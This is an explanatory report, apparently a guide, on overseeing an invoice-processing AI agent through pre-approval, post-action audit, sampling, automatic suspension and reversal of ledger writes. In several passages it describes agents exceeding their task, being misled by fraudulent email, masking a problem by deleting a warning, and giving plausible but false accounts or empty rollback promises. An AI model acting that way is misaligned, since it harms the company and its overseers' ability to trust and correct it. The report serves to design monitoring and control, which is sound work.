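Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the evidence that organising it helps further is weaker. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. But the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may be no effect. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

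Even the plainest screen produced a catch rate of 45 percent, more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found a higher rate than Anthropic's. In one arm of the experiment, 34 people without a software background approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They refused about 60 percent of the out-of-scope actions and spent an average of eight seconds on each decision. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Some of the 30 may have welcomed the call, so their approvals were not necessarily lapses of attention.

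A likely reason for the higher catch rates is that bad requests were common. They made up half of the requests in one study and 39 percent in the other, while Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The studies also used different people and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate this effect. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary the proportion of violations. The invented company, with one wrong invoice in 100, is closer to Anthropic's set-up than to the other two.

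None of these experiments observed people who approve invoices, ledger entries or personnel records for a living. The procurement scenarios come closest, but the volunteers who judged them couldn't call the supplier and didn't risk losing their jobs. A company can measure its own catch rate by adding known bad invoices to the review queue, as long as the gate discards them even when a reviewer approves them. It needs a fair number of these invoices to get a precise estimate. If reviewers caught 30 out of 60, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 37 to 63 percent.

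### Earlier evidence from cockpits

Aviation researchers found the same weakness in management by consent. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each scenario contained a conflict, either because the instructions had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried them out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

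*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains why pilots miss changes they don't expect. Pilots check that the instruments they expect to change have changed. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, and a pilot who doesn't expect the deletion doesn't look for it. Similarly, a supervisor asked to approve a supplier's new account number may check the number and miss that the write also removes a payment block on the supplier.

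Reviewers can also miss an error when the information they need is on the screen. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

People still like being asked for approval. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it gave them control. They tended to prefer management by exception when time was short or workload was high. A later experiment with drones, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, found better performance and lower workload at its two higher levels of autonomy than at its two lower ones, but some participants disliked only reviewing the drone's choices and wanted to confirm them first. In Yan's experiment, participants reported a high degree of control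 under all three designs, including the one that stopped the least. A supervisor's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that she is catching many bad writes.

### Earlier evidence from software delivery

Many companies require a change advisory board, a group outside the development team, to approve software changes before release. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports that DORA's 2019 research found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with a lower share of changes that failed. The research did support the hypothesis that heavy approval slows teams down and leads them to release larger batches less often, which makes failures more likely. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes an earlier result from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, that external approval slowed delivery and did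 not correlate with the failure rate. *The New Change Management*, from the consultancy Forrester, also found no link between sending every change to a board and a better failure rate.

These are correlations between organisations, and a company with fragile systems may well have both more approvals and more failures. DORA still recommends review, but by a colleague close to the work and supported by automated tests, because people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. For the invented company, that favours a supervisor who knows the suppliers over a distant committee. The finding about batches is also a warning, because supervisors who find single approvals tedious will start approving invoices 50 at a time.

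The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed technology changes made by financial firms in 2019 and found that the firms' approval boards had approved over 90 percent of the major changes they considered. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that some boards had never rejected one. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the regulator suggested that the boards might be acting more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, only 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident, so a good board could approve more than 90 percent of them, though a board that has never rejected a change is harder to defend.

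### What improves the catch rate, and at what cost

Showing reviewers the exact arguments of a write is the improvement that adds the least review time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, it cut unsafe approvals by about 12 percentage points and added seven seconds per decision. Also showing the original instruction and the history of earlier steps cut unsafe approvals by another 11 points and added 15 seconds.

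The best screen takes 17 seconds longer to read per invoice than the plainest one, which adds almost two hours a day for 400 invoices. Better-informed volunteers also refused more legitimate requests, 14 percent compared with 8 percent. At those rates, reviewers would wrongly refuse 57 of 400 sound invoices instead of 33, though the volunteers expected half of all requests to be bad and were probably more suspicious than accounts staff would be. They also rated the two screens with the most information as much more demanding, which could make fatigue worse over a full day.

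A summary of the consequences also requires the reviewer to trust whatever produced it. The volunteers saw only correct summaries. In a separate test, the monitoring software that produced the summaries detected 107 of 120 violations. Of the 80 violations that built up over several actions, it caught 69 when it could use its memory of earlier steps and only 16 when it could not. A reviewer who reads a confidently worded but wrong summary may do worse than one who reads none, so each statement should link to the log entries that support it.

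None of these studies tested showing old and new values side by side, but the cockpit findings are a good reason to do so. A list of every field the write would change, with its old and new values, would reveal the payment block that the supervisor did not think to check. The software must read the old values directly from the supplier file, since a misled agent could report them wrongly.

Sending reviewers fewer requests may help more than any redesign. If the company had reviewers check all 400 invoices at two minutes each, they would spend more than 13 hours a day on review. With four wrong invoices a day and a catch rate of 14 percent, they would stop about one wrong invoice every two days, and each catch would take roughly 24 hours of review. At 76 percent, the rate with the best screen, each catch would take a little over four hours. Even four hours is a lot of work to stop a 400-dollar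 mistake that someone could still correct before the payment date.

If only the 20 changes of bank details went to a person, she could give each one ten minutes and a phone call, and she would never reach 50 prompts in a day. But nobody would see a wrong invoice before it was committed. The company also has to choose carefully which writes to exempt. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' replay of past decisions, people had altered most of the translations that a "low-risk" rule would have exempted from review.

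### Reasons to keep a reviewer who misses a lot

A low catch rate doesn't remove the duty to have someone approve writes. DORA notes that regulations commonly require segregation of duties, and an approval gives auditors a named person who answers for the write. But that accountability means little if the company gives the reviewer 400 invoices a day without enough time to read them, then blames her for the one she missed.

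People can also know things that the software doesn't, such as whether they have agreed to an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier account, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before deployment cannot replace human judgement while the agent is running. This argument supports human oversight but doesn't show that people are good at it.

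The case is stronger for changes of bank details. The experiments measured what people notice on a screen, but the supervisor in the example catches the fraud by phoning the supplier. A tired reviewer who always makes that call will catch more false account numbers than an alert one who only reads the request. The company should therefore require the call and have the supervisor record whom she spoke to.

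Review may also deter the clerk who instructs an agent, or an employee who helps an outside fraudster, because both risk their careers if they are caught. None of these studies measured deterrence, but even a poor reviewer could have some effect on repeated fraud. If she stops each attempt with a probability of 13.6 percent, independently of the others, someone who tries ten times has a 77 percent chance of being stopped at least once. At the 5 percent that Anthropic measured late in a session, the chance falls to 40 percent. Either rate would discourage a fraudster much less if he needed to succeed only once.

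## Post-action audit: reviewing writes after they take effect

If a supervisor approves only changes to bank details in advance, the agent's 400 daily invoices enter the ledger before anyone has read them. In a post-action audit, a reviewer checks them later. The agent never has to wait for the reviewer, and the company can choose how many invoices to review. But any error the reviewer finds is already in the ledger, perhaps with many others like it.

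### From the commit to the verdict

The agent posts an invoice under its own account, and the entry takes effect at once. A separate account matters even more here than under blocking pre-approval, because no approver's name is recorded. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes how responsibility can still get lost when a person instructs one agent, which instructs a second, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation software keeps only one member of this chain, typically the most recent caller. The reviewer would then know which program posted the invoice but not who asked for it, so the log needs to store the whole chain.

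Just before committing a write, the system saves the before-image, which is the record's current stored value. For a change of bank details, this is the old account number, and for a new invoice, the before-image records that no entry existed.

Software then decides whether the write belongs in the review set, the writes that a person will check. A named reviewer compares each selected entry with the supplier's original invoice and gives a verdict before a deadline. She should be able to answer "right", "wrong" or "cannot tell". "Cannot tell" answers should not count as correct, or the agent's error rate will look lower than it is.

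A bad verdict starts a reversal, which the next section describes. It should also start a search for the same mistake among the writes nobody selected for review. If the agent recorded one courier's invoice as office supplies, software can list the other courier invoices for the reviewer. A bad verdict can also suspend the whole write class, so the gate holds every new invoice until someone finds the cause.

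### Optimistic security

Dean Povey of Queensland University of Technology presented this approach at a 1999 workshop under the name "optimistic security". In his example, the only bridge to a hospital is down on a stormy night. The night staff need information they normally have no right to see, the computer denies them access, and the patient dies. According to Zurko, in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*, Povey proposed allowing such questionable actions if they were accountable, auditable and recoverable, meaning that the organisation must know who acted and be able to check what they did and restore the data.

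Povey's *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999) turned these conditions into rules. The system still forbids clearly dangerous actions, and it may run other operations only if they have a compensating transaction, a further operation that returns the data to a valid state. Each operation must also write to an append-only log everything needed to reconstruct and reverse it.

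In Povey's Unix prototype, an action failed if an administrator had marked it as requiring recovery and the software could not reverse it. If the storage for recovery data filled up, the software aborted the session and undid its changes. The gate in front of a ledger should likewise refuse any write whose before-image it cannot save.

The scheme assumes that users mostly behave well, that they seldom need to do anything questionable, and that an administrator can repair the damage when they misbehave. An agent that posts 400 invoices a day doesn't fit the second assumption, and one that has read a fraudster's email may not fit the first. Zurko reports that the workshop's participants discussed at length whether the approach could extend to hostile programs. Povey also expected administrators to warn or punish users who abused their freedom, but a company can only correct an agent's instructions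 or restrict its access.

Povey himself advised against optimistic access for accounting and financial systems, because he thought the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits. He thought it suited places like hospitals better, where it may be better to "clean up the mess later". His objection applies fully to changes of bank details, but it is weaker for an invoice due in 30 days, because a person can still stop the payment run before any money leaves. He also expected most organisations to apply strict rules in general and allow optimistic access for a few kinds of action.

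### Audited emergency access in hospitals

Many hospitals let clinicians "break the glass", or override the normal limits on access to patient records in an emergency. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* gives the usual conditions as a mandatory justification, automatic logging and a later review. A draft ISO standard on audit trails for health records notes that no access policy can foresee every emergency, so log analysis becomes the main form of access control in those cases. Hospitals mostly use the override to view records, which nobody can reverse, so this practice tests whether people can audit a large log but not whether they can repair the data.

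The best-known evidence comes from *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006), which examined the logs of a hospital where staff used such overrides too often for them to count as exceptions. The hospital had recorded every override, but the log was huge, and many of the reasons in it were uninformative or came from a preset list. Rostad and Edsberg therefore concluded that auditing it for misuse was infeasible.

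Software can narrow the search, but it also raises false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) compared several detection methods on simulated hospital logs. In one comparison, the most sensitive method found 97.7 percent of the misuse. A different method was the most precise, but about a third of its alarms were false. Another approach reached 99.8 percent precision, but simulated misuse may be much easier to recognise than real misuse.

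There is better evidence that a quick response to misuse works. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) followed 444 employees of a medical centre whose monitoring system had caught them opening records without authorisation. The centre emailed 219 of them a warning the same night and sent the other 225 nothing. During the seven-month trial, 4 of those warned (2 percent) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40 percent). The article calls the trial non-randomised but says the centre chose the recipients at random. One author worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

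The monitoring system detected violations equally well in both groups, so detection without a warning left 40 percent of people repeating the offence. Human employees change their behaviour when they learn that someone is watching, but a company can't count on an agent to do the same. The company has to turn the verdict into a corrected instruction, a new rule in the gate or a suspension. Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the first, which suggests that after a bad verdict on one supplier's invoice, it is worth reviewing every later write for that supplier.

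Dekker proposed in a thesis that users do more of the work of an audit by later justifying their actions to an auditor with proofs that software can check. This may suit agents better than doctors, because an agent can easily attach to each write the invoice, the purchase order number and the rule it applied. Software can then check whether these match. The agent's own account of its reasoning is much weaker evidence, since a misled agent can give a plausible explanation for a bad write.

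### Choosing which writes to review

Reviewing all 400 invoices takes just as long after the commit as before it. Full review is practical only for small classes of writes, so the company has to choose which invoices to review.

In a random sample, every invoice has the same chance of selection. If a share p of the invoices is wrong and the reviewer checks n of them, the chance that she sees at least one error is

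1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5 percent and n = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951. So if at least 5 percent of the invoices were wrong, she would see an error at least 95 percent of the time. If all 59 are right, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. To support a rate below 1 percent, it needs 299 clean invoices, which takes five days at 60 a day. When every invoice checked is clean, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number checked. If one of the 59 is wrong, the limit rises to about 8 percent.

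The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognised 76 percent, the catch rate Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen, the company would need 78 clean invoices instead of 59, and 393 instead of 299. If she missed as much as Anthropic's testers did, the company could conclude from 59 apparently clean invoices only that the error rate was below 36 percent. A reviewer with the supplier's invoice next to the ledger entry should do better than those testers, and the company can again plant errors to measure how much better.

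Auditing a small random sample of writes is a good way to estimate the error rate, but it misses most individual errors. If four of each day's 400 invoices are wrong, a random sample of 59 will miss all four on 53 percent of days. Errors outside the sample stay in the ledger until someone finds them by other means.

A random sample is especially bad at finding rare, large errors. Suppose the agent enters a 400-dollar invoice as 40,000 dollars. A sample of 59 of the 400 invoices has a 15 percent chance of including it, so the reviewer will probably never see it. A clean sample would still correctly indicate that fewer than 5 percent of invoices are wrong, but that percentage doesn't account for the size of the error, which is 39,600 dollars here.

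Value-weighted sampling, which auditors call monetary unit sampling, selects dollars instead of invoices. Suppose the day's entries add up to 590,000 dollars and the reviewer has time for 59 selections. The software divides one by the other to get an interval of 10,000 dollars. It lists the invoices with a running total, picks a random dollar among the first 10,000, and then takes every ten-thousandth dollar after it. The reviewer checks the invoices that contain those dollars. The probability of selecting an invoice is its value divided by 10,000, up to a maximum of one:

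| Amount in the ledger | Chance in a random sample of 59 | Chance in a value-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| 400 dollars | 15% | 4% |
| 4,000 dollars | 15% | 40% |
| 40,000 dollars | 15% | 100% |

An error that inflates an amount is therefore more likely to be found. A clean sample also supports the rough conclusion that less than 5 percent of the day's value, or 29,500 dollars, is wrong. But the method is poor at finding amounts that are too small. A 40,000-dollar invoice entered as 400 has only a 4 percent chance of selection, and one that the agent never entered has none. To find these, the reviewer has to start from the suppliers' documents and look for the matching entries. A change of bank details has no amount, so the software could weight it by what the company owes the supplier.

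The company can also write rules that flag exceptions, such as a supplier's first invoice or an amount far above that supplier's usual one. Rules direct the reviewer to likely errors, but they catch only the kinds of error somebody thought of, and the error rate among flagged invoices can't be applied to the rest. Combining the rules with value-weighted selection makes sense, along with some random picks to catch unexpected errors. The software should select invoices after the commit, so that neither the agent nor the clerk instructing it can tell beforehand which ones will escape review.

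### How many errors build up during the exposure window

Suppose a faulty update at 09:00 makes the agent assign invoices to the wrong expense account. Suppliers still get the correct payments, but the company's spending reports are wrong. The agent posts 50 invoices an hour until 17:00. If the reviewer first looks at 09:00 the next day, as many as 400 invoices contain the error, and the oldest has been in the ledger for 24 hours. The exposure window stays open until someone has corrected them all.

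Now suppose she reviews five invoices every hour instead of 40 the next morning, which is the same amount of work. She starts at 10:00 and finds the first wrong invoice at 10:02. If she suspends the agent then, about 52 invoices are wrong instead of 400.

The gain is smaller when the error affects only some invoices, because her first sample may not include one. If one invoice in ten is wrong, a sample of five contains an error 41 percent of the time. On average, the agent will have posted about 12 wrong invoices by the time she stops it. The next-morning reviewer has a 98.5 percent chance of finding the problem, but by then the ledger contains about 40 wrong invoices.

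A daily value cap protects against a different mistake, inflated amounts. The cap has to exceed the value of a normal day, so the company might set it at 650,000 dollars. An agent that uses the wrong expense account never reaches it, because the amounts are normal. But if a misplaced decimal point made every amount ten times too large, the average invoice would rise from 1,475 to 14,750 dollars. The cap would stop the agent after 44 invoices, in less than an hour, even if nobody was watching. A limit on the number of invoices per hour similarly protects against an agent that gets stuck in a loop.

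A stricter version caps the total value posted since the last completed review. With a cap of $100,000, the gate would hold new invoices after about 67 of average size. Hourly review would keep the agent well below the cap, but if the reviewer missed a round, the agent would soon have to stop.

### When to suspend the agent

Suspending the agent at the first bad verdict keeps the damage small but would often interrupt it over an ordinary mistake. The company can instead choose a number, k, and have the agent stopped automatically after k bad verdicts in a day. The table assumes that a reviewer checks five invoices every hour and always judges them correctly.

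| Bad verdicts that trigger a stop (k) | Days with a stop when 1% of invoices are wrong | Chance of a stop on the first day when 10% are wrong | Average number of wrong invoices posted that day when 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 99% | 12 |
| 2 | 6% | 92% | 21 |
| 3 | under 1% | 78% | 28 |

For an agent that normally gets 1 percent of its invoices wrong, k = 2 looks like a reasonable compromise. It would interrupt normal work about once every three weeks and still catch a tenfold rise in errors on the first day nine times out of ten. For serious errors, k should be 1. For example, one false bank account is reason enough to suspend all changes to bank details.

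Mistaken verdicts could invalidate this calculation. The best-informed volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study wrongly refused 14 percent of sound requests. A reviewer who made the same error with invoices would reject five or six sound ones a day, and with k = 2 the agent would stop almost every day. A verdict of "bad" should therefore count toward the limit only if it cites the line of the supplier's document that contradicts the ledger.

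The stop also depends on how soon the verdicts arrive. If the company reviews invoices only the next morning, no value of k can stop the agent before it has processed the first day's 400 invoices.

### Required controls and common failures

A company that uses post-action audit needs at least these controls:

- **A separate account for the agent.** An administrator can then disable it without locking out a clerk.
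- **Caps on the rate and value of writes.** The gate must enforce them, because they have to work when no reviewer is present.
- **A review deadline for each write class.** It should fall before the next use of the data, such as the payment run for an amount or the monthly closing of the books for an expense account.
- **A named reviewer and a deputy.** Neither should be the person who instructs the agent.
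- **The power to suspend.** The reviewer must be able to stop the write class without first persuading the department that benefits from its speed.

An unread audit queue is probably the easiest failure to overlook. If reviewers stop checking invoices already in the ledger, work carries on as usual and managers may continue to believe that someone is checking. Under pre-approval, suppliers would go unpaid and soon complain. The cap on unreviewed value makes the neglect visible by halting the agent.

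Another common failure is a log that shows the change but not the basis for it. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by Markus Nispel of the network vendor Extreme Networks, describes two hypothetical agents that each repair a network fault overnight. One works within set limits and leaves its evidence and reasoning for the morning reviewer. The other also makes three broader changes that its constraints did not require it to flag, and the reviewer assumes all is well. Similarly, if a ledger entry showed that an agent had moved an invoice to another expense account but did not link to the invoice line or the rule behind the move, the reviewer could judge only whether the new account looked plausible.

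A bad entry is hardest to repair once other people have relied on it. Povey acknowledged this weakness in his prototype. A user could loosen the protection on the system's password file, and an administrator could restore it later but could never be sure what the user had done in the meantime. A supplier file has the same weakness. If the agent enters a false account number at 10:00, the payment run uses it at 15:00 and the agent restores the old number at 15:05, the file looks normal at 16:00. The reviewer therefore has to examine each write and anything that used it, because the current record can hide the fraud.

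### Cleanup or oversight

A critic could fairly object that review after the fact is cleanup rather than oversight, because the reviewer can't prevent the write she is judging. Povey more or less concedes the point with a phrase about cleaning up the mess. The objection is decisive for a payment or a change of bank details, because the money may be gone before the review.

Post-action audit is still defensible for routine invoices. Carefully reviewing all 400 beforehand takes a lot of time, and hurried review catches little. A person who reads 40 of them properly afterward will miss most isolated errors, but she has a good chance of noticing that the agent has started repeating a mistake, and she can stop it that day. She controls what the agent does next, which is a form of oversight even though she didn't approve the earlier invoices. Nispel also argues that people should evaluate outcomes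 and check that the system stayed within its limits, instead of reviewing every action. He works for a vendor and offers no measurements, but the numbers in the invoice example support his argument for this kind of write.

The reply holds only if someone can correct the entry before anyone acts on it and the reviewer has the power to stop the agent. If the company pays small invoices on the day they arrive, a reviewer who sees them the next morning can only deal with errors after the money has been sent.

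## Reversing a write that has already taken effect

Suspending the agent prevents further errors, but the wrong entries it has made stay in place until somebody reverses them. How much a reversal can undo depends on the kind of write and on what people and other systems have done with it since.

### What it means to undo a write

In the best case, nobody has used the false account number, and the company can restore the old one from the before-image with no lasting harm.

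Reversing a posted invoice usually requires a compensating action, a new write that cancels the business effect of an earlier one without erasing it. To correct a 400-dollar invoice entered as 4,000, an accountant posts a reversing entry of minus 4,000 and then the right invoice. All three entries stay visible and add up to 400 dollars.

Sometimes the company recovers only part of what it lost. If it pays 12,000 dollars to a fraudster and the bank gets 7,000 back, correcting the ledger won't recover the other 5,000. Some writes have effects that nobody can undo. If the agent sends one supplier's prices to a competitor, the competitor still knows them after the message is deleted.

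*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the old state must have been recorded in full, whoever restores it must already have the power to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The false account number can meet all three conditions at 10:00 but fails the last at 15:00, when the bank acts on it.

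### Formal measures of reversibility

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study users who change their instructions while an agent is still working. They divide the agent's actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. (Elsewhere the word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect.)
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. If a is the action and a⁻¹ its inverse, then doing a and afterwards a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Creating a file is reversible because the agent can delete it.
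- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee.
- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. A settled payment is their example.

The reversibility ratio of a task is then

ρ = (idempotent and reversible tools) / (all tools available for the task).

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has five tools: read a supplier file, read an invoice, change bank details, post an invoice and send a payment run. The first three are idempotent or reversible, so ρ = 3/5 = 0.6.

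Zhai and colleagues conclude that at least 1 − ρ of the agent's steps, here 40 percent, will be hard or impossible to undo. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If an agent reads nine documents for every invoice it posts, only one step in ten is hard to undo. The ratio also puts each tool in a fixed class, although a change of bank details that is reversible at 10:00 may be irreversible by 15:05.

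Their main argument holds despite both objections. Once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible step that turns out to be wrong, a better model can't avoid the consequences, because they come from the action rather than the planning. A company can reduce them only by changing the tools, for instance by adding a cancel function or moving the irreversible step to the end of the task.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a score from 0 to 1. Before the agent acts, their software searches a hand-written list of inverse actions for a way to undo each step. A step with an exact inverse scores w, the list author's confidence in that entry. A step that the company can only compensate for scores w × (1 − loss), where loss represents something like a cancellation fee. An irreversible step scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and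 the software blocks anything below 0.80.

With w = 1 and a loss of 0.1 for the extra ledger entries, posting an invoice would score 0.9 and pass. A plan that posts the invoice and then pays it would score 0. These numbers are less exact than they look because a person chose them, and a listed inverse may still fail when somebody tries it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this.

In tests on simulated customer-service tasks, the average task score improved with the software in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline domain it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models, but in retail it fell for five of the six, by as much as 0.24. A gate that blocks every hard-to-undo action also blocks legitimate ones. The task score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so the gate may still have been worthwhile.

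Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. They labelled 333 as changing nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 (57 percent) as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. These are draft labels written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft and 67 were for a class that is harder to undo. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools, so their figures don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

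Some of the labels are also deliberately cautious. A general tool for changing database records is labelled irreversible, but in Waghmare and Sufi's own tests a saved copy of the old values was enough to reverse its changes. Whether a write can be reversed often depends on whether someone saved the old values.

### One invoice from posting to a closed period

Suppose the agent enters the 400-dollar invoice as 4,000 on 3 March. Until the payment run on 17 March, one accountant can fix the error in a few minutes by posting a reversing entry and a corrected invoice, and nobody outside the company needs to know.

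On 17 March the company pays the supplier 3,600 dollars too much. The accountant can still correct the ledger, which will then show that the supplier owes the company 3,600 dollars. But the company recovers the money only if the supplier refunds it or deducts it from later invoices, and a supplier in financial trouble may do neither.

On 5 April the company closes its books for March and sends the month's results to its managers and its bank. Accounting programs normally block new entries dated in a closed period, so the accountant has to date the correction in April. March's costs remain 3,600 dollars too high, and April's come out 3,600 too low. The annual total is right if both months belong to the same financial year. A senior manager might reopen March and reissue the reports for a large error, but not for 3,600 dollars.

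Correcting the mistake involved more people as time passed, even though the mistake itself had not grown. At first one person could fix it as a routine task, but later the correction involved the supplier and possibly everyone who had read the March figures. A second check before the month closes can catch mistakes that the review before the payment run missed.

### Rollback, sagas, tentative writes and snapshots

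People use "rollback" for several different mechanisms, and only some of them work after a commit.

In a database, rollback discards a group of changes that has not yet committed, so it cannot undo changes that have. Waghmare and Sufi confirmed this with a tool that updates records in SQLite, a small database program. Each update had committed by the time the tool returned, so there was no open transaction for a later rollback command to discard. An agent that promises to "roll back if anything goes wrong" may therefore be unable to do so.

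Keeping one transaction open for a whole business process would hold up everyone else who needs the same records. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 as an alternative. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a saga as a series of small transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that commit separately, each paired with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed transactions in reverse order, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

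Suppose the agent registers a new supplier, posts its invoice and then fails to add the invoice to the payment run. The saga reverses the invoice and then deactivates the supplier. However, other people can see and use the intermediate results before the saga reverses them. If a clerk has meanwhile posted a second invoice for the new supplier, that invoice is left attached to an inactive supplier.

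A tentative write avoids the problem by not taking full effect at first. The agent parks the invoice or reserves part of a budget, and the reservation expires unless somebody confirms it by a deadline. The 30-minute timer described at the start did the opposite and let the write through if nobody responded. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) also distinguish tentative writes from full ones. They say that in systems outside the agent's control, software can revert a change that was only staged but has to compensate for any other change. They propose that these systems offer functions for staging, validating and reverting changes, which many lack today. One drawback of reservations is that a genuine invoice also expires if the person who should confirm it is on holiday.

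Restoring a snapshot returns a whole file or database to an earlier moment. It is the most thorough method, but also the most dangerous for a shared ledger. If the company restored its 10:00 snapshot at 16:00 to remove one bad entry, it would also lose about 300 invoices, 15 changes of bank details and everything its clerks had done in those six hours. The bank would still have made the 15:00 payments, but the restored ledger would list the invoices they covered as unpaid, so the next payment run could pay them again.

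Waghmare and Sufi measured this effect on small text files. An agent edited a file, a second person made a later change, and the software then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

| Method | Later change in another paragraph | Later change to the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole snapshot | Erased the later change, 4 of 4 | Erased the later change, 4 of 4 |
| Restore only if nobody has touched the file since | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |
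| Merge, removing only the agent's edit | Removed the edit and kept the later change, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

The four files differed only in their characters and line endings, so the counts show how the methods behave but don't estimate how often restoration fails in practice. In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the software undid the agent's work by deleting the table. This also deleted the other person's row, a loss that is easy to overlook because the database again matched its original state exactly.

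A snapshot is still useful as a source of old values. The company can load it on a separate machine, look up the fields the agent damaged and copy back only those.

### Carrying out a reversal

Suppose the reviewer discovers at 16:00 that the account number the agent entered at 10:00 belongs to a fraudster, and that the 15:00 run sent 12,000 dollars there to settle three invoices.

She first needs a list of everything that relied on the number. A log of writes shows the change but not who read it afterwards. Mraz and colleagues found the same gap in the software that coordinates groups of agents, which typically tracks the order of tasks but not the data each task reads. They propose recording each task's "footprint", which is everything it reads and writes. For the supplier file, the company would record which version of the bank details each payment used.

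A cruder approach undoes everything from the earliest mistake onward. Zhai and colleagues use this rule when a user's new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, it gave results about as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. The rule suits a single task in which each step builds on the last, but in the ledger it would also reverse the 300 later invoices, nearly all of them correct.

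Next, the software has to check for legitimate changes made since 10:00. A clerk may have updated the supplier's phone number at 11:00, and restoring the whole record from the before-image would erase that update. It is safer to restore only the account number, and only if the file still contains the number the agent entered. When Waghmare and Sufi reversed database updates on this condition, the command restored the old values even if someone had since changed another record. If someone had changed the same record, the command did nothing, which leaves the decision to a person. An "undo last change" button does not make this check. In a test with Git, a program that stores versions of files, the equivalent command removed a colleague's later change and left the agent's in place.

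The order of the steps matters too. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a gate that blocks compensation for a record while other valid records still depend on it. Sagas likewise undo the latest step first. Here, though, reversing the payments first would make the three invoices payable again while the false number was still in the supplier file, and another payment run could send the fraudster a second 12,000 dollars. The company should block all payments to the supplier before it reverses anything.

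A reversal is also a write, so somebody has to authorise it. Otherwise, a fraudster who couldn't get a new account number approved could ask the agent to "restore" one. The agent may prepare the reversal, but the reversal should go through the same approval process as any other change of bank details, with an approver who did not request it.

The approver should also check that the repair doesn't alter or delete evidence of the problem. An agent told to clear a mismatch between the ledger and the bank could do so by deleting the warning. In a set of constructed cases, simple repair software accepted 20 repairs that hid a problem without solving it. Chang and Geng's gate rejected all 20 and accepted the eight valid repairs. Chang and Geng wrote both the rules and the cases, so the result shows that the gate applies its rules. A company would still have to write good rules of its own.

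Each step of a reversal needs an idempotency key, as an approved invoice does, so that it takes effect only once. If the software reversed a 4,000-dollar invoice twice, the ledger would show the supplier owing the company 4,000 dollars. If a step fails, the software should stop and tell a person which steps it has completed.

Finally, someone has to reconcile the ledger with the bank's and the supplier's statements. The software may report every step as complete even if the bank has returned only $7,000 of the $12,000. The company still owes the supplier the full $12,000 and has to record the missing $5,000 as a loss or as a claim against someone.

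### How well agents undo their own work

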